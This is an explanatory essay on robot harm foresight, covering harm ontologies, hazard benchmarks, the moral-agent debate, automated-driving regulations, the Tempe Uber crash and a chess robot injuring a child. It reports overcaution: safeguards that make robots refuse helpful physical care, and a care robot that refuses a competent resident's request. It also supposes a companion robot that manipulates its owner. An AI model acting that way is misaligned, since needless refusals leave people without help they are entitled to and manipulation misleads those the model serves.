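| Step | An infant is beside the coin | A healthy adult is beside the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the objects | A coin, within reach | A coin, within reach |
| Attach properties | Small, hard, easy to swallow | Small, hard, easy to swallow |
| Detect people and their vulnerabilities | An infant, who puts things in the mouth and has a narrow airway | An adult, who is unlikely to put a coin in the mouth |
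| Infer the hazard | Choking | None worth acting on |
| Possible action | Pick up the coin, or block the way and call a parent | Leave it, or tidy it up later |

The coin is the same in both columns. Hutler and colleagues therefore treat dangerousness as a relation between an object and a person, not as a property of the object. An object is dangerous to someone if it has a property that can harm people with a certain vulnerability, the person has that vulnerability, and the person may be exposed to the property. If any of these conditions is not met, the inference that the object is dangerous to that person fails. For example, a coin on a high shelf is still small enough to block an infant's narrow airway, but the third condition is not met because the infant cannot reach it.

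The word "adult" in the table is only a rough guide. An adult with advanced dementia may also put small objects in the mouth, so a robot that decided by age alone would leave the coin beside her. It would be better to judge vulnerability by the person's behaviour and health, as far as the robot can know them. The robot may also mistake a button battery for a coin, since the two look much alike from across a room, but a swallowed battery can burn a child's throat. The robot would still be right to pick the battery up, but if the child had already swallowed it, the robot might give the parent the wrong warning.

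Mistakes also accumulate across steps. If each of the four steps before the action is correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are correct only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Designers can make some of these errors harmless by choosing a cautious default. For example, the robot could treat any unidentified small object near an infant as something the infant might swallow. It would then pick up a few harmless buttons, which would be a minor nuisance.

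The ontology and the consequence engine would work well together. The ontology records that an infant can choke on a coin, and the engine's simulation can estimate whether a particular infant will reach one within the next ten seconds. The estimate affects how the robot should respond, because calling a parent in from the garden is useless if the child will have the coin in their mouth before the parent arrives. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* similarly warns against handing a problem to someone who has too little time or information to deal with it.

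Another advantage of a harm ontology is that people can inspect it. If the robot snatches something from a child, a technician can follow the links from "small" to "choking" and check whether they were correct. But in 2023 the ontology was unfinished and Hutler and colleagues reported no test of it, so it's unclear how well the inferences work in a cluttered house.

### Harms that a camera cannot see

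Hutler and colleagues want the ontology to cover non-physical harms, including damage to someone's dignity and harm to people who value an object for aesthetic or cultural reasons. A robot can estimate the size of a coin from a camera image, but it cannot tell from the image what an old cup means to its owner.

Suppose a robot throws away a chipped cup that belonged to a resident's late husband. The chip suggests a small risk of cut lips, so getting rid of the cup looks like an improvement. But the robot can't know what the cup means to the resident unless someone tells it. A sensible rule would be to ask before throwing away anything personal, so that nobody has to catalogue every object's sentimental value.

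A robot can also damage someone's dignity while doing its job perfectly. It might remind a resident in front of her neighbours that it is time to change her incontinence pad, a reminder she would welcome in private. To recognise the harm, the robot has to detect who else can hear and know which subjects people prefer to keep private. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* distinguishes physical harms, which depend on human biology, from harms like this one, which depend mainly on the victim being a person.

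Some emotional harms come from people's attachment to the robot. Hutler and colleagues cite research in which elderly patients became as attached to AIBO, Sony's robot dog, as to real animals. They conclude that a robot that inspires such feelings must avoid causing distress or accidentally manipulating people. For example, a companion robot programmed to say it will miss its owner might lead her to cancel a visit to her daughter. Nothing the robot said would look harmful on its own, and the manufacturer may only have wanted the robot to seem friendly.

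Hutler and colleagues consider the bump on Betty's toe too slight to count as a harm, and the same threshold seems reasonable for feelings. If every unpleasant feeling counted as a harm, a robot could hardly refuse anybody anything. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* sets a lower threshold, counting a teammate's disappointment, insecurity or worry as a harm in itself, and says that engineers' usual measures of risk wrongly omit these feelings. They are therefore worth measuring when testing a robot, but a robot that treated every disappointment as a reason to stop would be of little use.

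Philosophers have not agreed on a general definition of harm that would settle these cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that none of the earlier definitions can handle the many examples in the literature, and proposes a formal one based on causation, with autonomous systems in mind. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to compare an outcome with. If a robot forgets to bring a resident her usual biscuit, she is worse off than on other days but no worse off than if she had never owned a robot. A designer can leave that case undecided, but will need to decide whether the robot harms her if it forgets her insulin.

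### What "crush" and "poison" tell a designer

However the designers define harm, they still have to fill the ontology with particular harms, and a team that lists only the dangers it can think of will miss some. Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, propose a more systematic method that starts from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which they call "thick harm verbs". In philosophy, a thick concept both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. A thick harm verb conveys something about how the injury happens and also that it is bad.

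Jebari and Greenberg analyse each verb to find the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a robot would have to track. For "crush", an analyst might begin by noting that something presses on a body with more force than the body can bear. There is usually also a second surface, since a person who can step back is only pushed. A robot therefore needs to track the force of its arm and whether there is a wall behind the person. A designer who thought only about collisions might limit the arm's speed and forget the wall, although a slow arm can also crush someone.

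"Poison" requires a different set of features: a substance, a way for it to enter the body, a sufficient dose and a susceptible victim. The robot may need to read labels, keep track of what somebody has already taken and know their allergies. Poisoning can also take hours to show, so a simulation that covers only the next ten seconds would predict no harm from a double dose of heart medicine.

Whether a verb like "crush" describes harm depends on context, as it does with a surgeon's incision. An analyst should therefore extract features that include what the robot is acting on, its task and whether the person affected has agreed. Without these features, a kitchen robot might classify crushing garlic as harmful and refuse to do it.

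Jebari and Greenberg use large language models to help human analysts with this work. An analyst might use a model to generate possible features of "crush", for example, and then decide which belong in the specification. This is a more modest use than having the model determine in the moment whether a robot's next movement is safe. An analyst has time to reject a bad suggestion, and people can inspect the finished list.

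The method probably works best for injuries that happen quickly and have a familiar name. English also has verbs for harming people by omission, such as "neglect" and "starve", but "neglect" conveys very little about how the harm happens. A designer could not learn from it how long a resident can safely lie on the floor after a fall. Similarly, "humiliate" gives the result but not the many ways of causing it. For these harms, designers would still need to ask nurses, residents and families what goes wrong.

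### Testing the models that drive robots

Some robots now use vision-language models, which take in images and text, instead of a hand-built catalogue. Such a model may already have learned from its training data that infants choke on coins, so designers don't have to write that fact down. However, because they can't look it up in a graph, they depend more on tests to find out what the model recognises.

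Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models of this kind recognise physical hazards. The first, released in 2025, draws partly on hospital reports of real injuries, which include accidents that a design team might never imagine. A model that recognises a hazard in a test may still fail to prevent an injury in practice, for instance because the robot's camera is pointing elsewhere or its arm takes too long to stop.

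A high score can also hide many false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 of a household robot's actions would be dangerous, and its model detects 95% of the dangerous actions but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. In 1,000 actions it would raise about 21 alarms, about 20 of them false. The same model would look excellent on a test set in which half the examples are dangerous.

*On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports a related problem in two case studies of safeguards on vision-language models that generate forceful robot movements. The safeguards reduced harmful behaviour, but they also reduced helpful behaviour in tasks that involved handling parts of the human body. This is a serious problem for a care robot, because helping someone out of a chair requires a firm push in the right place. If the robot refuses to touch the person, they may try to stand alone and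 fall.

Two case studies cannot show how common this problem is, and models have changed a good deal since May 2025. But the studies do suggest that a test should report both how often a robot carries out harmful actions and how often it refuses helpful ones, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score if the test counted only harmful actions.

### Does a robot need moral rules?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, two philosophers of technology, think much of this work has the wrong aim. They argued in 2018 that engineers can prevent harm through ordinary safety engineering and don't need to build "artificial moral agents", machines that reason about right and wrong. On this view, a robot that picks up coins near infants is simply a safe robot, like a lawnmower whose blade stops when somebody lifts it.

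They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that advises a human on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. The situation is a matter of life and death, but the human makes the final decision. Even a machine with a moral role may not need to reason morally. Care robots have such a role in much the way that therapy dogs do, and nobody tries to breed therapy dogs to be moral.

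*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers, who disagree with one another almost as much as with the critics. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson reply that autonomous machines are already on the way and their actions matter ethically, so somebody has to work out how they should behave. The Andersons would keep a human involved where people disagree about the ethics. They blame a machine's bad behaviour on the people who designed and built it.

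Adam Poulsen agrees with the critics about surgical robots. He thinks good design is enough to make them safe, and that making ethical decisions during an operation could disrupt the robot's main job and injure the patient. Care robots are different, in his view, because good care depends on what each person values. A robot that cannot work out that a resident needs company may keep her physically safe while she becomes lonely. He would still restrict a care robot's moral decisions to situations that people have specified in advance.

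Ben Byford replies that in some settings a machine has to act before a person could make a considered decision, so keeping a human in charge is impractical. Fabio Fossa thinks the answer depends on the task. If a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, delegating the whole job to an autonomous machine also delegates some of that judgement. Tidying up coins takes very little moral judgement, but deciding whether to overrule a resident takes a lot.

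Winfield built one of the best-known ethical robots, but he is sceptical that using such robots in the real world would be wise. He regards the work as a scientific attempt to find out whether moral behaviour can be modelled on a computer. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes his robot as able to consider only one kind of moral factor, the consequences of an action, which falls well short of choosing the right action all things considered.

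Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) argue in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* that a service robot cannot be truly ethical unless it explicitly deliberates about the implications of its actions. They borrow the idea of intelligent disobedience from guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. Their robot starts with fixed objectives, such as keeping people safe, then works out what the person wants and how they expect to get it. If the request conflicts with a fixed objective, the robot looks for an alternative or refuses.

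Paster and colleagues give the example of Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression and lives in a care home that forbids smoking. He misses cigarettes, and asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum, which is closer. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants to smoke, declines to fetch it, and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues recognise that the cigarettes might worsen his breathing but that refusing his request might worsen his depression.

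They acknowledge weaknesses in this plan, which they had not yet tested. The bag might contain a telephone that Mohammed wants to use to relax. The robot also assumes that he shares its concern for his health, when he might prefer to smoke, and the framework leaves designers to decide when a robot should disobey. These are serious weaknesses. The bag belongs to Mohammed, and if he is competent to make his own decisions, the robot should probably bring it and leave the staff to enforce the smoking ban.

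Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* gives a case in which the robot's reasoning would be more useful. A child asks a robot to throw a ball, intending to duck so that the ball flies out of an open window. To predict this, the robot has to consider the child's intentions as well as the ball's path. The article argues that robots must reason explicitly about consequences and compare them with social and moral principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that a robot which never throws anything towards an open window doesn't need to reason about the child's intentions. That rule would handle this case, but a designer cannot write a separate rule for every request that might go wrong.

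Safety engineering is therefore enough for many physical hazards, particularly those that a robot can avoid without restricting anyone's choices. But engineers still make moral decisions when they set the robot's limits. Winfield and colleagues' ratings of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall are moral judgements, even in a program called a safety system, because they make a robot knock into a person for her own good. For someone with brittle bones, 4 is probably too low, and a nurse should be able to find that rating and change it.

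## Automated cars and collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

Regulators have already written limits of foreseeability and ability into law for one kind of robot. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car for long periods without help from the driver. A system in use "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The word "foreseeable" draws on the same ideas as negligence law, and "preventable" resembles Hutler and colleagues' limits on what a robot can do. Before engineers can test a car against either word, someone has to define it in measurable terms, such as distances and times.

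The regulation also requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely and without causing another one. A car that detects a piano on a motorway in time must stop for it, even though nobody expects one there. Foreseeability therefore matters mainly when designers decide which dangers the car must be able to handle.

### The conditions a car is built for

A manufacturer has to declare the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to drive without help. These can include the type of road, speed, weather, traffic and time of day. The regulation itself allows drivers to use the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself when it has to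 pull over.

The domain combines the limits of task and ability. A lane-keeping system has no duty to drive through a village, just as the eldercare robot has no duty to climb stairs. But the lane-keeping system has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain, ask the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, reduce the danger by itself, for example by stopping.

A company might declare a narrow domain to avoid responsibility, much as the eldercare robot's maker could remove its microphone. The regulation prevents one version of this by basing the car's top speed on the distance at which its sensors can reliably detect things, with an allowance for wear. At any speed it uses, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or person in its lane. A car that takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about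 136 metres from 130 km/h, so a manufacturer that fits a short-range sensor has to sell a slower car.

Designers also have to prepare for surprises inside the domain. The regulation defines an "unplanned event" as one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. Designers can't predict which truck will lose its load, or where, but they only need to foresee that kind of event, just as the workmen in *Hughes* only needed to foresee that a lamp could burn a child, not exactly how.

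The regulation treats pedestrians similarly. They are not supposed to be on these roads, but at up to 60 km/h the car must avoid a person who walks across in plain view at no more than 5 km/h and whom it would otherwise hit with the middle of its front. At higher speeds, the system needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The regulation thus treats a person on the motorway as foreseeable at any speed, but requires the car to avoid them only at the lower speeds.

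### A competent and careful driver in numbers

An annex to the regulation compares the car with a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to decide which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver would have crashed too, the collision counts as unpreventable by human standards. The annex applies this test to three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals something slower, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It offers two models of the driver as guidance.

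| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the driver respond to a cut-in | The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, and a collision is less than 2 seconds away | The cars' predicted paths conflict, and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s to react | 0.75 s |
| Braking | About 7.6 m/s², building up over 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

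Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a van ahead in the next lane, travelling at 14 m/s, starts to move into the car's lane. The gap closes by 6 metres every second. A model 1 driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, during which the gap shrinks by 6.9 metres. It shrinks by another 3.1 metres as the braking builds up and by 0.9 metres more before the speeds match, about 11 metres in total. The collision was therefore preventable if the van was 12 metres ahead when it began to leave its lane, but not if it was 10 metres ahead, because the model driver would have hit it too.

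Model 2 imitates a driver who slows down gently before an emergency develops. It assumes the other car might brake at 7 m/s² and calculates two gaps, one long enough for comfortable braking and one too short even for hard braking. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s in the same lane, the annex's formulas have model 2 take no precaution while the gap is above about 40 metres. At 31 metres it brakes at about half the full comfortable rate of 4 m/s², and below about 22 metres it brakes at the full rate. A second calculation raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent.

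For cut-ins, the main text of the regulation also has a formula that applies directly to the car. The car must avoid the collision if

time to collision > speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Timing starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. By then, the other vehicle must have been in view and moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. It must also keep to a steady, lower speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second adds a short delay.

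For the van, the formula gives 6/12 + 0.35 = 0.85 seconds, or a gap of about 5 metres. This is less than model 1's 11 metres because the gap is measured later, when the van is already over the line. With a speed difference of 50 km/h, as when a fast car comes up behind a truck, the minimum gap rises to about 21 metres.

If the van swerves across when the car is 3 metres away, the car can hit it without breaking the rule. Even then, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. The regulation therefore requires the car to avoid collisions within certain limits and to try to avoid them beyond those limits.

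Because the threshold depends on how well the simulated driver brakes, a maker cannot reduce its car's responsibilities by fitting weak brakes. The standard is also only a minimum. According to the annex, an automated system may prevent some collisions that a person could not, and the general rule requires it to do so when it safely can.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

The standard can be no better than its simulated driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, point out that the regulation does not explain how model 1's values were chosen. They tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers.

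For each near-crash, they reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video and other data, then removed the human driver's response, so that the car continued at a constant speed. Each model then controlled the braking while the other vehicle followed its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

Model 1 braked in 34 of the events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human had. The median delay was half a second. It crashed three times, although none of the human drivers had. Model 2 never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and in five events it was more than 2 seconds early. In one event, it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

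All three of model 1's crashes involved a vehicle that moved sideways quickly. Model 1 waits the same 1.15 seconds before braking, however urgent the danger is. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.9 metres wide, a car drifting across at 0.5 m/s is only 15 centimetres over the line when model 1 starts to brake, but a car moving across at 1.5 m/s is already 1.3 metres over. A person who sees a car swerving would probably brake sooner.

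The human drivers avoided every crash partly because the study looked at near-crashes and excluded crashes. Only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original selection were crashes, though, so including them would have made little difference. Olleja and colleagues also left out events with distracted drivers, which should have made the humans look better, and events that looked less dangerous on video, which probably made them look worse. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. On balance, Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a good model should have braked earlier than these people did, but model 1 usually braked later.

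Thirty-eight cut-ins are a small sample, and the test did not cover the regulation's other two situations. But the three crashes show that model 1 can classify a collision as unpreventable when an ordinary driver avoided it. A manufacturer could then pass a test based on model 1 with a car that is worse at avoiding collisions than ordinary drivers.

Model 2 may have the opposite problem and set the standard too high. If it slows down when a neighbouring car first wobbles, it will have more room when that car swerves across two seconds later. The collision would then count as preventable, although even a careful person might have ignored the wobble and crashed. Demanding more from a machine than from a person is less of a problem than demanding too little, since the machine's sensors do not tire. But a car that brakes at every wobble is a nuisance, and the driver behind may run into it.

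### Which collisions are foreseeable?

The driver models deal with prevention. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a way to calculate foreseeability from traffic data. An analyst first lists the kinds of situation that can occur within the operational design domain, such as cut-ins, and then counts how often each occurs per hour of driving. Finally, the analyst works out how extreme each kind can get, for example how close a vehicle comes when it cuts in.

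The last step uses kernel density estimation, which fits a smooth curve to the recorded values without assuming the curve's shape. The curve shows how likely each value is, including values that nobody recorded. The analyst then chooses a threshold and finds the range of values that a driver is very unlikely to go outside in an hour of driving. Situations inside that range are reasonably foreseeable, so designers have to prepare for them.

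In their example, de Gelder and Op den Camp set the threshold at 1% per hour and used 63 hours of driving data. They estimated that the chance of a car cutting in closer than 0.81 metres during an hour's driving is less than 1%. The corresponding limit for a car ahead that slows down was a deceleration of 5.47 m/s².

They then estimated whether a skilled and attentive driver could prevent the collisions. They ran many simulations of each situation, with values drawn from the curves, and concentrated some runs on the most dangerous cases because crashes would otherwise be too rare to measure. The simulated driver crashed in about 1 in 310 cut-ins, 1 in 4,100 cases where the car ahead slowed down, and 1 in 21 million cases where it approached a slower vehicle.

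The figure for cut-ins is hard to believe, because it implies that a commuter who met one cut-in a day would crash about once a year. Skilled drivers do much better than that. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that their simple driver model may make the results less realistic. Like the test of the UN models, this result suggests that a formula for preventable collisions needs checking against real drivers before anyone relies on it.

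The threshold is a larger problem. A risk of 1% per hour sounds remote to one driver, but a company may operate thousands of cars. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States combined in 2025. If each drove for ten hours a day, together they would meet each kind of "unforeseeable" situation with that risk about 800 times a day. The companies would know this from their own records by the end of the first week.

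De Gelder and Op den Camp recognise this and suggest a much lower threshold for large fleets, but a lower threshold requires more data. Even at 1%, an event that happens once in 100 hours may not appear in 63 hours of driving, so the limit depends on how far the analyst trusts the end of the curve. The data must also match the domain, because a curve based on dry motorways is of little use for wet ones.

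Frequency alone also doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. Most drivers can drive far more than 100 hours on motorways without meeting a pedestrian, so a 1% threshold would probably make such an encounter unforeseeable. The lane-keeping regulation requires manufacturers to prepare for it anyway. That seems right, because a collision with a pedestrian can easily be fatal, and everyone knows that people sometimes get out of broken-down cars.

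### How hard might the car ahead brake?

A designer who knows which situations to prepare for still has to make assumptions about how other people will behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, gives a minimum list of these assumptions. For example, designers must assume some limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, and consider how quickly a car in the next lane might move sideways. The standard specifies which assumptions to make but leaves the numbers to manufacturers and regulators.

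The numbers matter a great deal. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed in 2017. They wanted rules precise enough to guarantee that an automated car would never be to blame for an accident, provided that other road users stayed within stated limits. One rule gives the shortest safe gap behind another car:

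gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the automated car and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The automated car takes *ρ* seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of no more than *c*.

Suppose an automated car is following another car and both are travelling at 20 m/s. The automated car takes 1 second to respond when the car ahead starts to brake, and could be accelerating at 3 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². In that case, the automated car travels 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres before it starts to brake, and its speed rises to 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8 = 66.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

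Nothing in the next table changes except the assumption about the car ahead.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Origin of the assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5.47 m/s² | De Gelder and Op den Camp's limit for 1% per hour | 51 m |
| 6 m/s² | A milder assumption, for comparison | 54 m |
| 7 m/s² | Model 2 in the UN regulation | 59 m |
| 8 m/s² | The example above | 63 m |
| No limit | The car ahead hits something and stops dead | 88 m |

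If the designers assume that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the automated car may follow at 54 metres. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car hits it, the formula puts the collision outside the automated car's responsibility, because the other driver braked harder than the designers had assumed anyone would. If they had assumed 8 m/s², the same collision at the same distance would be the automated car's fault. The designers' assumption about other drivers therefore determines how much care the automated car has to take.

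A manufacturer has an incentive to choose the lower figure, because its customers will prefer a car that keeps up with the traffic and because a lower figure makes the company look less responsible for collisions. But the highest figure is not necessarily the best, since longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane of automated cars travelling at 20 m/s could carry about 1,210 cars an hour at the 54-metre gap and about 1,060 at the 63-metre gap. Human drivers would also move into the longer gaps, creating new cut-ins.

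The assumption about the automated car's own braking is just as important. At 60 km/h, the United Nations regulation sets a minimum following distance of 26.7 metres, whereas the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives about 49 metres with the values in the worked example. If the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the formula's gap falls to about 33 metres. The manufacturer can test its own brakes, but it cannot control how hard the driver in front brakes. Nor can it assume gentle braking under the regulation, which requires the automated car to avoid hitting the car ahead even if that car brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too closely.

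### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. She was not at a crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found serious faults in the software.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The investigators found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

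The collision was easily preventable by the standards of the lane-keeping regulation, although that regulation came later and would not have covered this road. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, so it was roughly 110 metres away when it first detected her. With model 2's reaction time and hardest braking, it could have stopped in about 47 metres. The software could have taken three seconds to classify her, and the car could still have stopped in time.

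It was also foreseeable, because everyone who drives in a city has seen people cross between junctions. The designers may have relied on the rule that pedestrians should use crosswalks, which is poor evidence of where people will actually walk. The lane-keeping regulation avoids this mistake by requiring cars to stop for pedestrians even on roads where pedestrians are banned.

Herzberg's death therefore shows a different kind of error from choosing 6 m/s² when 8 would be safer. A wrong number makes the car leave too short a gap, but the car still responds to the danger. Here, the designers had left out a whole type of behaviour, so the software could not make a good prediction, even with a better estimate of walking speed. A standard list of assumptions is more useful against this sort of error, because an examiner can compare it with the design and notice what is missing.

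The omission does not shrink the car's sphere of responsibility. As with the robot that left laundry on the stairs, missing software does not excuse a harm that the machine itself causes. The company gave the car the task of driving on city streets, which includes avoiding people who cross them, and put it on a road its software was not ready for.

### The rules adopted in 2026

City streets are outside the lane-keeping regulation, but new rules will cover them. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The Korea Herald reports that the forum held two votes on identical rules because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted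 in the first, all in favour. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

The rules were not yet in force in early October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object, which means at least 13 if there are still 62.

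Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, says that a system must perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain, including in critical situations and when something fails. The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also show how it manages safety and must monitor its cars after selling them. Monitoring should help establish which events are foreseeable, since a company that records 800 strange cut-ins a day can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

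A single standard for every kind of road is harder to express in numbers than one for motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the guidance on the new rules. Under the proposal, the competent and careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. Manufacturers may use a simulated driver, a description of good driving behaviour or both, with no presumption that any one approach is better.

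Given the test on the 38 near-crashes, this flexibility is useful because regulators would not be stuck with a model that brakes too late. But it also lets a manufacturer propose the standard for judging its own car. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities that approve cars have the data and expertise to reject a weak proposal.

The British government has the same difficulty. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation on those principles, *Automated Vehicles* (2026), proposes to set the standard at exactly that level. It reports that members of the public in six workshops gave the phrase moderate support but often found it ambiguous. They found it easier to describe a careful driver's behaviour than to say how many accidents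 such a driver should have.

Accident rates are easier to measure. In research cited by the Department for Transport, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Other companies' cars may do worse, and these are Waymo's own figures, but they are still good evidence that a fleet can be safer than average drivers.

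A low average crash rate does not mean that a fleet avoids every collision it should. A company could greatly reduce crashes caused by drunkenness and tiredness and still sell a car that is not designed to anticipate people crossing between junctions. Its excellent average would not make those people any harder to foresee. The lane-keeping regulation's wording is better here because it forbids *any* collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, however good the car's record is otherwise.

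## Accidents in which a person acted first

When a robot injures somebody, its maker can often point to something a person did first, such as a driver looking away from the road or a child putting his hand on the chessboard too early. If that act was the real cause of the harm, the harm may fall outside the robot's sphere of responsibility, and the maker may owe nothing.

In law, an intervening act is conduct by someone else that comes between the original carelessness and the harm. With a robot, the original carelessness is usually a design decision made months or years earlier, so a driver's act is still an intervening act even if it comes a second before the robot's. Generally, a foreseeable intervening act does not break the chain of causation, but an unforeseeable one may.

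A Kentucky court applied this rule in 1910, after a railroad carelessly let gasoline escape into a street and a man struck a match, causing an explosion. The railroad could be liable if he was only lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to ignite the gasoline, because it had no reason to expect arson. Deliberate acts can be foreseeable, though, and a company that makes security robots, for example, has to expect burglars.

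As with the harm itself, the general kind of accident has to be foreseeable, but the details do not. In 1980 the New York Court of Appeals considered a case in which a contractor had put too flimsy a barrier around a hole in a road. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove through the barrier and hit a workman. The contractor did not need to foresee the missed medicine, because it could easily foresee that a car might come through the barrier. The driver was also at fault. When a person's act does not break the chain of causation, the contractor, or a robot's maker, shares responsibility for the harm with that person.

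### Misuse that a designer should expect

Safety rules apply the same idea to a robot's users. The machine-safety standard ISO 12100 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include carelessness, lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way to do a job, and the behaviour of children. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines it as use that does not fit an AI system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

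The AI Act's definition is slightly circular, since it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. ISO's wording is more practical because a designer can find out what is readily predictable by watching people use the machine. In both, the word "misuse" is a little misleading because it suggests that the user is to blame, when the term is meant to cover behaviour the designer should plan for.

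A maker who plans for a misuse cannot always prevent it. The maker of a kitchen knife can foresee that people will cut themselves, but any knife sharp enough to cut food can also cut a finger. A maker therefore has two possible defences. One is that nobody could have foreseen what the person did, and the other is that no reasonable design would have prevented the harm. The two are easy to confuse, particularly when the person behaved badly.

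### The chess robot and the hurried move

A chess robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at the Moscow Open in July 2022. According to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger*, he was one of the city's 30 best players in the under-nines category. He finished the tournament in a cast while volunteers recorded his moves, and his parents wanted to contact the public prosecutor.

Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said that the boy should have given the robot time to answer his move but had hurried, and the robot grabbed him. Sergei Smagin, another chess official, told a state news agency that there were safety rules and that the boy had probably broken them "in time trouble" (The Moscow Times, 2022). Smagin added that this was the first such incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people.

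Chess players in "time trouble" are running short of time on the clock, so they hurry. In his explanation, Smagin therefore comes close to admitting that the boy's haste was foreseeable. The robot's opponent was also a child, and under ISO 12100 designers should consider how children behave. The workmen in *Hughes* had to expect that a boy might play with a lamp, and it is easier to foresee that a boy playing chess will reach for a piece.

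The safety rule is a weak defence because Smagin also said that the boy had not realised he had to wait. Even a seven-year-old who knows the rule may forget it when he is excited. The 15 years without an incident are better evidence for the organisers, but Smagin was counting only injuries. Perhaps hundreds of players had reached in too soon and pulled back in time, in which case the operators had plenty of warning.

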